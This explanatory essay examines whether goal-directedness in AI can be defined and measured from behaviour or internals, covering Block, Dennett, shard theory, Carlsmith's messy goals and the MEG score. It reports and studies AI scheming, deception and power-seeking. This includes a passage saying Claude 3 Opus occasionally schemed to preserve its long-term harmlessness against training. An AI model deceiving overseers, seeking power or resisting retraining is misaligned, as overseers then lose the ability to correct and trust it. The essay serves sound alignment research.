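The best-known challenge to judging minds by behaviour is Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which attacks the idea that a system is intelligent if it can hold a sensible conversation. Human judges are easily fooled, as Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist showed in the 1960s. The program mostly looked for key words, so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it would ask what else came to mind about their father. Even so, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore gives his opponents a better definition of intelligence, one that doesn't depend on a judge. It requires the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might type.

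He then imagines a machine that meets this definition by using a giant table. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. It might sound like a witty and thoughtful person, but it only looks up entries. Block concludes that the machine has no intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on what produces it.

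Block's argument requires only that some ways of producing behaviour don't count as intelligent. He doesn't think that a system must work as people do. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, he says, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychological mechanisms were different.

A condition that Bennett tentatively suggests could help decide whether a bundle of heuristics is more like the Martians or the table. In a real thinker, two responses that serve the same goal may be more likely to use some of the same internal machinery. The rows of a table don't share any of the work of finding an answer. Models, however, use many of the same arithmetic neurons for sums in symbols, words and code, so these networks look more like the Martians, at least when they do arithmetic.

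One reply to Block is that the table is impossibly large. If a person could choose from only 100 remarks at each turn, ten turns would allow 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ different sequences, and an hour of real conversation allows more sequences than there are atoms in the observable universe. Block accepts that nobody could build the machine, but says that a definition fails if even a merely possible case contradicts it. That is a fair point about definitions, but it has less force as a warning about systems we might actually meet. Dennett points out that a brain is finite and compact, so it must have some efficient way to produce such varied behaviour. When a system of limited size behaves in rich ways, we can therefore infer something about its insides. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, adds that something must have filled in the table, and that the agency may lie in whatever did so.

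*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's verbal behaviour itself shows its lack of intelligence. Questions about the news, for example, could expose this, because a table that programmers finished last year can't contain well-informed answers about this morning's events.

Block's example is about intelligence, but a similar one works for goals. Imagine a mouse with a table that gives the best move at every point in every maze of up to 100 corridors. Block could reasonably deny that the mouse wants the cheese. In any of those mazes, we would still predict its route correctly by assuming that it does. In a maze with 101 corridors, the table would give us no reason to expect any particular behaviour. The objection therefore counts more against Dennett's account of what an agent is than against his claim that the stance predicts behaviour.

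### A body controlled from Mars

Peacocke raised a further problem in *Sense and Content* (1983). He imagined a human-looking body with no brain. Radio signals carry its sensory input to a computer on Mars, which sends back instructions for moving the muscles. The computer stores a vast but finite list of what a typical person would do, given each possible history of stimulation. The body would act just like a person, so Dennett's account seems to imply that it has beliefs and desires, but most people would call it a puppet.

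In this case, the computer's list raises Block's problem again, and the radio link raises a question about where the agent is. Chris Leong isolated that second question in a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), an Alignment Forum post about Dennett's view. In Leong's example, a metal ball might seem to chase things around a table when a hidden magnet is moving it. Leong says the ball isn't an agent on its own, because it has no goals inside it and no way of considering what would happen if it acted differently.

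A defender of the stance can answer that the pattern is real, but we have drawn the boundary in the wrong place, because the body and the computer produce the pattern together. We can check this by blocking the radio signal. The body then collapses, which we would not have predicted from its own supposed desires. This is a good answer to the question about location, but it doesn't solve the problem of the list, so anyone who found Block's table convincing will still object to the combined system.

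The same point applies to more ordinary cases. If a person approves every step a program takes, the goal that best predicts the program's behaviour may be the person's, and it may stop predicting that behaviour once the person stops approving steps.

### Does agency depend on the observer?

Dennett's Martian example began as an objection from Robert Nozick. He suggested that beings who could predict us from physics alone would have no more need to credit us with beliefs than an engineer has to credit a thermostat with them. If so, we might be believers only from the viewpoint of less intelligent observers.

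Dennett says that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it would work is an objective fact. He imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human who overhears one side of a telephone call. The human learns from the call that Mrs Gardner's husband is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian gets the same answer by calculating the whole journey, including the moment when the car slows at a junction and so avoids a collision. A Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires would find the human's success miraculous.

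Dennett told this story to show that the Martians would be missing something, even if we didn't look like agents to them. People who apply his idea to AI sometimes draw nearly the opposite lesson. jbkjr writes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, although there is an objective fact about how well the stance works for a given observer. In a summary of jbkjr's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that humans may not look like agents to the Martians.

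Dennett accepts that some dependence on the observer remains. Suppose Brown and Jones each describe Ella's beliefs and desires. Both descriptions predict her behaviour well, and each treats some of what she does as noise. They agree about nearly everything, but Brown's implies that she will take her own life and Jones's implies that she won't. Dennett says there may be no deeper fact about which description gives her real beliefs. Even if Brown turns out to be right about her death, Jones may have been right about other things that Brown got wrong.

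Dennett is probably right that two such descriptions could predict equally well overall. But this is troubling for anyone who cares mainly about one decision, because when the descriptions disagree about something that has never happened before, we can't tell from their overall records which one to trust.

### Why expect the pattern to continue?

This was Shah's main complaint in his exchange with jbkjr. People who argue that AI is risky predict that a system will do something new after deployment, perhaps something that leads to human extinction. They usually explain this by saying that the system will be an agent with the wrong goal. But if being an agent just means being predictable by the intentional stance, we need a reason to expect the stance to keep working in circumstances that nobody has observed. Shah concluded that anyone who accepts the definition ought to think "well, I guess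 AI risk wasn't actually about agency".

jbkjr replied that we can require a description of a system's goals to work in new situations as well as old ones. To find such a description, we would need further assumptions about how the system is built and what kinds of solution its training favours. The intentional stance would still tell us what we mean by an agent, and the further assumptions would tell us why to expect the same behaviour elsewhere. Shah agreed with all of this. That leaves the stance with a fairly modest role in the argument about power. It can express the prediction that a system will keep pursuing a goal, but it can't supply the evidence for it. The same is true of the formal measures of goal-directedness that researchers have since built on the stance.

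Bennett had already run into this problem with his own account. In his example, Joe hates about forty of the cities he knows, each for a different reason, and they happen to be exactly the ones with ward systems. "Joe hates cities with ward systems" is true of every case so far, but it gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city he visits. In principle, it could be the same kind of coincidence that an animal's many different behaviours all get it food. If so, we couldn't use its goal to predict how it would respond to an unfamiliar clue.

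Bennett offers two reasons why the pattern might not be a coincidence, evolution and learning. If a species has kept many mechanisms because they help it get food, it has probably kept others for the same reason, including some we haven't seen in action. We would have a similar reason to expect unseen mechanisms if a designer had chosen them for that purpose. An animal that learns, dropping methods when they stop working and picking up new ones that succeed, is likely to find ways of getting food that we have never seen it use.

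These reasons support different predictions. Evolution can prepare an animal only for conditions its ancestors met. Bennett imagines an animal that inherits a huge repertoire of responses and cannot change them. It would seem intelligent until its surroundings changed, and a modest number of changes would kill it. He bets that no such animals exist, because evolution would be unlikely to produce so much complexity without some ability to learn.

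This partly answers the argument that heuristics which look purposeful in training need not produce any particular outcome in other situations. If training kept a network's heuristics because together they brought about some outcome, we have a reason to expect the network to have other heuristics that help bring it about, at least in situations like those in training. To expect the same in very different situations, we would want evidence that the network can detect and correct its failures after deployment.

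The three-rule mouse has a designer, so we can expect it to do well in another maze of the usual kind. But it can't learn, so if following the left wall takes it around a free-standing block, it will keep circling. A mouse that dropped failing rules might well escape, though that would depend largely on how it measured failure. If it learned from the smell of cheese, it might become very good at finding the smell but stop at a grating with the cheese on the other side.

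## The middle view that goal-directedness can be real but messy

To predict what a mouse will do when the smell of cheese no longer leads to cheese, we need to know something about how the mouse works inside. Similarly, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo thinks Dennett's stance helps only when we already have a good idea of what a system's goals are likely to be. We have that for people and chess computers, but not for a neural network with a trillion parameters. Ngo therefore defines agency by the kind of thinking a system does, though he doesn't require any one part of the system to hold the goal.

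### Six ingredients of agency

Ngo lists six abilities:

- Self-awareness: understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: considering a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: taking account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: working as a unit to carry out the plan it judges best, which is a form of unity of purpose.
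- Flexibility: changing the plan when circumstances change.

All six come in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. A calculator probably has none of them. A GPS navigator has a little consequentialism, because it sends drivers around traffic jams. An advanced physics model might represent the world in great detail without representing itself. The mouse that searches a map does some planning, but only as far as the cheese. The three-rule mouse has a little flexibility and not much of the other five.

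Ngo doubts that these abilities come automatically with intelligence. The human visual system does very useful processing without goals of its own, and he can imagine question-answering systems becoming extremely capable without goals too. But he sees reasons to expect more agency. Training in open-ended environments rewards systems that plan ahead, and companies will want systems that can work out how to do tasks nobody trained them on.

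Other researchers have drawn up similar profiles. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grade systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and compare a Go program, a self-driving car and two chatbots. Leonard Dung's "agency profile", which *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) summarizes, includes planning and the ability to act for reasons. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale for purpose that gives 0 to a purely reactive system and 1 to a system that can restate its goal but is easy to redirect. Profiles like these can help people decide how much oversight a system needs, but they don't explain how a system could come to have goals without a single part that holds them.

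### Values that become active in context

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope developed with Alex Turner, offers an explanation. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, uses friendship as its example. When a friend smiles, the reward centre in your brain becomes active, and your brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke. Repeated often enough, this produces a "shard", an influence on your decisions that becomes active in situations involving friends.

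A shard can be as simple as a rule for grabbing any rubbish that comes into view, but it can also influence planning. In another of Turner and Pope's examples, a child's "juice shard" makes the child more likely to adopt plans that lead to juice according to the child's world model. Such a shard could get the child to open a cupboard for the first time, which a rule for grabbing visible juice could not. So a system whose values depend on context may still search through plans and choose among them by their outcomes.

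Human values may be more spread out than even the word "shard" suggests. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) describes the warmth of seeing a friend again after the old patterns of spending time together have become unfamiliar. The warmth may fade quickly because nothing draws you back into those patterns, so the value of a friendship can't be just that feeling, or any other single concept or plan. The essay leaves open whether a better-organized mind would keep its values in one place.

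Some evidence suggests that AI models express different values in different contexts. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) identified 3,307 values in hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models and studied how these values varied by context. This is only weak support for shard theory, because a model might stress accuracy in one conversation and kindness in another while pursuing the same aim in both.

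Ngo is sympathetic to shard theory but thinks it misses how much a mind's values can change as the mind makes them more systematic. In *Value systematization* (2023), he describes how an agent can come to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever that seems useful. An AI that values curiosity and access to tools might similarly come to value power over the world.

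Another objection to this account is that a mind with many values has no obvious reason to give any of them up. One commenter suggested that the mind could use the simpler value as a shortcut in planning and keep checking the results against its original values. Ngo replied that when the original values conflict, it is often unclear what they imply. Many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one, but wrong to push someone onto the tracks to stop it. They may also think that using a lever instead of your hands makes no moral difference. A simpler value would resolve this conflict, but it would also change some of what they cared about.

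This is a plausible way for messy values to become cleaner, but Ngo doesn't claim it is inevitable. People rarely feel the need to systematize their taste in food, and he suspects that AIs may systematize their values much less than humans do. Values can also become narrower. A network that values resources in general may end up valuing only money if money is the only resource in its further training.

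### A goal slot or a tangle

Carlsmith argues that discussions of misaligned AI usually rely on a picture of the mind much like the one Belrose and Pope attack as "goal realism". In the picture he describes, a "goal slot" is attached to an engine made up of a world model, an ability to reason about how to achieve goals, and other skills.

Carlsmith calls a system cleanly goal-directed if it really divides up in this way. Its goal-directedness is messy if it comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, each active in certain situations, making it hard to separate final goals from means, skills and beliefs.

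He admits he isn't fully clear about the distinction. One difficulty is that even the cleanest planner consists of small computations that have no goals of their own, so finding such computations inside a network doesn't show that its goals are messy. A better test might be whether we could change what the system aims at without rebuilding the skills it uses to get there. We could make the map-searching mouse look for water by changing one word in its program, and it could still plan a route. The three-rule mouse is harder to redirect because turning towards the smell of cheese is both its aim and its method. Clean water has no smell, so we would have to give the mouse a new way of finding things.

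Carlsmith expects advanced AI to fall somewhere between the two extremes. One consideration is that people want AI systems to handle varied and unfamiliar tasks the way a person can, by working out what to do from a description and often doing a decent job on the first try. Explicit reasoning about means is well suited to this, unlike rules that work only in familiar situations.

The need for speed favors instinct over explicit reasoning. A trader with good instincts for the bond market will often do better than one who reasons explicitly about every trade, although the same instincts might fail in cryptocurrency markets. Every real mind has limited resources and meets a limited range of situations, so more explicit reasoning won't always improve its performance.

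Both pressures have shaped human beings. We can plan a career, but we also take a cookie without deciding to when we pass the jar. We follow rules such as "honesty is the best policy" without calculating each time whether honesty serves our goals. Carlsmith thinks AIs at roughly human level, and even somewhat above it, will plausibly have a similar mixture.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) adds a reason why training might reduce the messiness. Suppose a network meets a new kind of training task where none of its specialized motives apply, but it can tell what would earn a high reward. Training will then strengthen whatever general motive makes it act on that knowledge, such as a desire for reward. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, even across many tasks. One motive for each kind could then be enough, and training may still leave the network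 with a patchwork of motives.

Messy goals can still lead a system to seek power. Carlsmith gives people as an example, and Ngo points out that humanity took over the world without anyone planning centuries ahead. Many individuals only had to extend their influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further. That history is evidence of what many messy minds can do together over thousands of years, but it is weaker evidence about whether one messy AI would carry out a long and secret plan.

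### Bob and Fred

Carlsmith illustrates how values and skills can mix by imagining two equally intelligent, fit and hard-working people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a soft-hearted animal rights campaigner who plans to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about the animals or the money, but he loves doing every task on the farm as efficiently as possible.

Fred will probably be better at the job. Bob will push the animals into their cages less roughly, and horror and disgust will distract him. Bob has a good reason to work as hard as Fred, but his compassion also affects what he notices and how he moves, so he can't simply switch it off at work.

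If AI minds are like this, training would have a harder time producing a schemer through a small edit. Changing one desire wouldn't turn Fred into Bob, because Fred would also need different tastes, habits and patterns of attention. The idea that training might move a network to a nearby schemer's goal assumes instead that all the network's skills would then serve that goal, as they would if it had a goal slot. Developers who found a bad goal in a messy network would presumably also struggle to correct it with a small edit.

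A messy schemer might also do a task worse than a system that cares about the task itself. Arguments that training could favour schemers usually assume that the two would perform about equally well. Bob does worse, so training that rewards performance would tend to favour Fred. But Carlsmith notes that spies can do well in governments they despise, and that many people do good work just for the money. Bob is also an extreme case because his job conflicts directly with his values. Someone who took the same job to save up for a boat might do it nearly as well as Fred. An AI whose hidden goal had nothing to do with its daily work might likewise do that work nearly as well as one that cared about it.

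Carlsmith suggests more tentatively that scheming requires cleaner goals than ordinary helpfulness. An assistant that answers short requests can earn much of its reward through good habits. A schemer may have the same habits, but they must depend on its calculation that behaving well will bring it power, and it must be ready to drop them when the time comes. Carlsmith's example is AlphaStar, a program that adapts flexibly to win the video game StarCraft but is brittle in other ways. It would have to be much more goal-directed to play well as part of a long-term plan to gain power.

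A schemer may not need a single goal that governs everything it does. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rarely schemed, but it did so for animal welfare in some contexts and to preserve its long-term harmlessness in others. Although it may have held both values all along, the example suggests that scheming may require only a long-term aim that can override habit in certain situations.

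### Harm from harmless parts

Nate Soares argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that it may not be possible to make a messy network safe by finding its harmful parts and training them away, because there may be no such parts. On his account, an AI may deceive people because deception would serve its objectives and the AI has general skills for using helpful facts. As it learns more of these skills, they tend to combine in ways that exploit the usefulness of deception, even if no single skill looks deceptive.

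An accountant can round figures, decide which results to put first and leave out details that would bore the reader. Each skill is useful and harmless by itself, but together they can hide a loss. Forbidding all three would make it hard to write any report. Soares similarly thinks it would be difficult to train deception out of an AI without also damaging its general intelligence.

His argument applies only to bundles of heuristics in which something selects combinations because they serve an objective, as happens in search. Otherwise, there is no particular reason for the skills to combine into deception. *Thoughts on solving deep deception*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, proposes making honesty one of the objectives. An AI that wanted not to deceive people would have a reason to check the effects of its own actions, and it could use its general skills to do so. This would help if developers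 could reliably give an AI that goal, but doing so is a large part of the problem.

A system's parts may not reveal how the whole will behave. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), Carlsmith argues that a mix of strange drives need not lead to disaster. He says human behaviour also comes from such a mix, so what matters is how the whole system behaves, including in unfamiliar situations. He thinks AIs with strange drives might still reliably refuse chances to seize power, but he calls it extremely dangerous to depend on this once AIs are smarter than people.

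### What the arguments require

Messiness weakens some arguments about AI agency more than others. One such argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with most goals. Carlsmith says this can lead an AI to go rogue only if planning drives its behaviour in the case at hand, it sticks to its plan, and at least some of its motives concern outcomes far enough in the future for power to be useful. Humans often fail to stick to their plans, such as going to the gym. In 2025 he thought existing AI agents already met many of his conditions.

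Even then, seeking power has to look better to the AI than the alternatives. Carlsmith compares this to an employee who has a 50% chance of getting away with stealing $10 million from her company, though she would have to spend her life on the run. The money would be useful to her, but whether she tries to steal it also depends on how much she likes her present life, how strongly she objects to lying, and how afraid she is of getting caught. Similarly, a mind with many local scruples might turn down power that would help with its long-term aims.

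Goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, is easiest to understand in a system with clearly separate parts. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann describe a planner with one learned model that predicts the results of its actions and another that scores those results. If the scoring model is wrong, better predictions make the planner better at pursuing the wrong outcome. But they don't think the problem requires separate models. A single network could represent outcomes and plans implicitly, and it could have several goals, some good and some bad, that interact in complicated ways.

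| Argument | What it requires of the system's internals | What messiness changes |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence: power helps with most goals, so the system will seek it | Planning that drives behaviour, a world model that shows how power would help, some long-term aims, and enough unity of purpose to finish a plan | The system can still seek power, but habits and scruples may stop it |
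| Money pumps: circular preferences lose resources, so capable systems will get rid of them | Nothing in particular for the losses, which depend only on choices; for the circles to disappear, the system or its training must respond to the losses | Circles are more likely, and may last wherever nobody exploits them |
| Scheming: the system behaves well in training in order to gain power later | An understanding that it is in training, goals that extend beyond the current task, and good behaviour that depends on a calculation about power | Scheming is harder to produce by a small edit and may hurt performance, but could still occur in some contexts |
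| Goal misgeneralization: the system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation | Skills that still work in the new situation, and goals or heuristics that still steer towards one outcome there; no separate goal slot | Goals and skills may fail together, which makes the system less competent at pursuing the wrong goal |

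## Whether goal-directedness can be measured from behaviour

If goal-directedness can be messy and come in degrees, it would help to be able to measure how much of it a system has. Large networks are hard to interpret internally, so many attempts at a measure start from behaviour. The simplest approach is to look for a utility function that the behaviour maximizes, but such a function always exists, so finding one doesn't show that a system is goal-directed.

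### A robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah's example is a robot that does nothing but twitch. Suppose a fixed program moves its arm left or right once a second. We can define a utility function like this:

U(history, action) = 1 if the program would take that action after that history, and 0 otherwise

After ten seconds the robot has 10 units of utility, more than any other sequence of moves would have earned, so it has maximized utility. The construction doesn't depend on what the program does, so it works equally well for a chess computer or a thermostat. Random behaviour fits too, because a utility function that gives every action the same value makes every choice optimal.

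AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* restates Shah's point that any behaviour is consistent with maximizing expected utility, given some utility function. Even a mouse with circular preferences among cheeses, which keeps swapping one for another, is maximizing utility if it values a history with many swaps. So we can't infer whether an advanced AI will seek power from the fact that it maximizes some utility function. We need a further reason to think that it cares about outcomes, such as how its developers trained it.

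If we allowed only utility functions that score the state of the world at a given moment, and not those that depend on actions or histories, we would also exclude things people care about, such as winning a race without having cheated.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved a stronger version of the result. For any deterministic behaviour, some goal and environment make that behaviour the only optimal one. For example, the environment can be one where any deviation from the behaviour makes the goal impossible to reach. They suspect that such an explanation will rarely, if ever, help us understand a real agent. But because one always exists, no test can identify agents just by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal in some environment.

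A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to stop someone from unplugging it, whereas Shah's robot would go on twitching until the power went off. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, agrees with Shah that being able to fit a utility function to a system doesn't prove it is goal-directed. He argues that a better sign is whether it is a good idea to model the system as a utility maximizer. It isn't for Shah's robot, because the utility function would just copy the robot's program.

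### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They compare two ways of describing a system. A device description specifies how the system responds to each input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. They give the two equal odds at the start and then apply Bayes' rule:

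P(agent given behaviour) = P(behaviour given agent) / [P(behaviour given agent) + P(behaviour given device)]

The probability of the behaviour given an agent is a weighted average over a list of goals, and the probability given a device is a weighted average over a list of devices. Averaging limits how much we can favour the agent description by inventing goals to fit the behaviour. If we added a tailor-made goal for every possible behaviour, each would get only a tiny share of the weight, and the agent description would not predict any particular behaviour.

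Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices they considered react only to the kind of square in front and the last move. There are 24 combinations of these, with four possible responses to each, which gives more than 10¹⁴ devices. The agents try to reach one of the four balloons and make mistakes at an unknown rate. The odds below follow from the paper's reported likelihoods.

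| What the triangle does | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

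The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect trip to the magenta one. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so even a poor route is unlikely to end there by accident.

Orseau and colleagues also tested a triangle that moved towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description predicted this path better than the agent description when agents had to keep one goal, but much worse when agents could occasionally change goals. The result for a system whose goals depend on context can therefore depend on whether the tester allowed for goal changes.

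A bundle of heuristics can count as an agent on this test. Orseau and colleagues give the example of one network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can play at a high level without any search, by reacting to the position on the board. Its description as a device would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while its description as an agent, "it wants to win at Go", is very short. A thermostat is on the borderline because both of its descriptions are short. By the same reasoning, a mouse that only follows the left wall is a device, and the mouse with 300 rules is closer to an agent.

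The triviality problem partly remains. The circling triangle is classified as a device partly because "run in circles" isn't on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues discuss using a list of every goal a computer could calculate, with less weight on goals that take longer to describe. The result depends on how steeply the weights fall. They warn that with one natural choice everything may look like an agent, and suggest doubling the penalty for length to compensate. There is no obviously correct penalty, and they describe the final probability as subjective.

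### Scoring a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replaced the choice between two categories with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

To get a prediction out of a utility function, they need to say how well the system pursues it. They don't assume perfection. For each level of expected utility that is possible, they take the policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as it can be. Call these the model policies. The score of the system's actual policy π is then:

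MEG(π) = max over model policies q of E[ sum over decisions of ( ln q(action given observation) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here n is the number of available actions, ln is the natural logarithm, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and a piece of cheese appears on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse sees the cheese and picks a direction. Reaching the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. For a single decision like this one, the model policies give each action a probability proportional to exp(β × utility), where β sets how strongly the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random.

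Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best model policy has β = ln 2, which gives the two directions weights of 2 and ½, and so probabilities of 80% and 20%. The calculation is:

1. The average log probability of the mouse's moves under this model is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
2. For a random guess, it is ln 0.5 = −0.69.
3. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best model predicts every move with certainty, so its average log probability is 0 and the score is 0.69.

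MacDermott and colleagues proved three properties of the measure:

- Adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any number except zero, leaves the score unchanged.
- The score is never below 0 or above the sum of ln n over all decisions. Random behaviour scores 0, and a policy that is the only best one for the utility function gets the maximum.
- If the system's decisions can't affect the utility, the score is 0.

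The first property allows multiplication by −1, which turns the goal of reaching the cheese into the goal of avoiding it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues think this fits the idea behind the measure, since always avoiding the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than always finding it. Anyone who dislikes this result can give negative scores to policies that do worse than chance.

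The third property means that a hungry mouse in a locked cage gets a goal-directedness score of 0 for the cheese outside. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) uses constraints of this kind to argue that behaviour alone is an inadequate guide to agency, because a system's surroundings may prevent it from doing things it is capable of. MacDermott and colleagues accept part of this argument, saying that the score measures evidence and that a low score doesn't show that a goal is absent.

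Easy goals also provide little evidence. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a small grid to a goal area without being blown off a cliff. When the goal was a single square, the best policy scored 37.8 for goal-directedness towards the reward it was trained to earn. With a goal area of three squares, the best policy scored only 16.8, because more ways of behaving would have done well. But when the researchers searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

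Searching for the best utility function brings the triviality problem back. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility function over its own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would be pointless. They therefore leave out the actions and consider only utility functions over chosen variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. The twitching robot then scores 0 for nearly anything we might care about. But if the chosen variables include the position of its arm, some utility function over arm positions might fit the twitches very well. The measure works only if someone has already made a sensible choice of which variables the system's goals might concern.

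### A lookup table and a planner

The mouse that searches a map and the mouse whose table of moves covers mazes of up to 100 corridors get the same score in any maze the table covers. In a maze with three junctions, two ways to turn at each, and one shortest route, both take that route every time, so both score 3 × ln 2 = 2.08. The formula uses only the probabilities of the mouse's actions, not what produces them. The agent-or-device test can't tell the two mice apart either, for the same reason.

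The mice's scores differ only in a larger maze, and we could not have predicted the difference from their scores in small mazes. If the second mouse finds nothing in its table and turns at random, its score falls to 0, while the planner still scores 0.69 at each junction.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure shows how well a utility function predicts behaviour only in the situations tested, and that the score can change in others. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move, because that move may take them to different parts of the maze.

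An earlier method from Zachary Kenton and colleagues deals with change more directly. It treats a system as an agent if its policy adapts when someone changes how the environment works, which is close to the test of moving the cheese or blocking a corridor. MacDermott and colleagues criticise the method because the modeller has to label some variables as "mechanisms" of the environment, and the same mouse can count as an agent or not depending on the labels. They still think scoring behaviour under such changes might help separate a system's real goals from ones that merely fit the original tests. This seems the most promising repair, although it can only show how the system behaves under the changes that somebody tries.

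### Reading internal states as beliefs

Since behaviour can't distinguish the table from the planner, one might examine their internal states instead. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, asked when a machine's internal states can consistently be read as beliefs. They assign a set of probabilities to every state. The reading is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's probabilities are the ones Bayes' rule would give.

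One of their examples is a machine that receives two inputs, which we can call heads and tails, and stores the number of heads minus the number of tails. We can interpret the machine as deciding which of two coins it is seeing, one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads a third of the time. Each head doubles the odds on the first coin and each tail halves them. On this reading, when the stored number is 3, the machine believes at odds of 8 to 1 that it is seeing the first coin.

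But we could equally say that one coin lands heads three-quarters of the time and the other one-quarter. Each head then triples the odds, so the same stored number stands for odds of 27 to 1. Both readings are consistent, and studying the machine's workings could not decide between them. Virgo and colleagues suggest that we might have to look elsewhere, for example at what the machine's designer intended.

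Every machine also has a trivial interpretation, in which it has nothing to learn. More interesting interpretations are harder to find, so we learn something about how the machine works by finding one. But the machine could still be a lookup table. A table that stores everything that has happened so far can be interpreted as having almost any beliefs, because we can assign to each history whatever probabilities Bayes' rule gives for it.

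*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to systems that act. Whenever a system can keep itself or its surroundings within some range that an observer regards as good, the observer can interpret the system as having and updating beliefs about its environment, though the beliefs may be trivial. The observer chooses the range and the interpretation, but the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real, as in Dennett's account.

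### Can any such measure be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured from behaviour. Some of their objections are stronger than others.

Rajcic and Søgaard begin with cases where random wandering is as good as any other strategy, either because there is no cheese in the grid or because a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They say that wandering then can't be distinguished from pursuing the goal, so MacDermott's definition is too permissive. But the measure gives every policy a score of 0 in these cases. They reply that 0 is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but a measure of evidence should give every policy 0 when there is no evidence.

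They are more convincing when they say that a measure should separate having a goal from being able to reach it. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 whether it is half-hearted or has a poor sense of smell. Similarly, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent's moves became less optimal in larger and more cluttered grids, which need not mean that it wanted the goal any less. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss one remedy, which is to measure the system's abilities separately and then assess how fully it uses them.

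The simple causal diagrams behind the measure no longer work when there are two mice and each one's best move depends on what the other will do. The alternatives quickly require too much computation. This is a serious practical limit, since real AI systems deal with people and with one another, but difficulty in calculating goal-directedness does not by itself make it a matter of opinion.

Rajcic and Søgaard also criticize attempts to find goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, which Rajcic and Søgaard take as a sign that networks can realize the same goal in too many ways for a classifier to recognize it. They admit that the fault may lie with the classifiers, and other researchers have looked for goals in a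 network's activity instead of its weights. The result doesn't count against MEG or the agent-or-device test, since if many mechanisms can serve one goal, that is a reason to measure behaviour.

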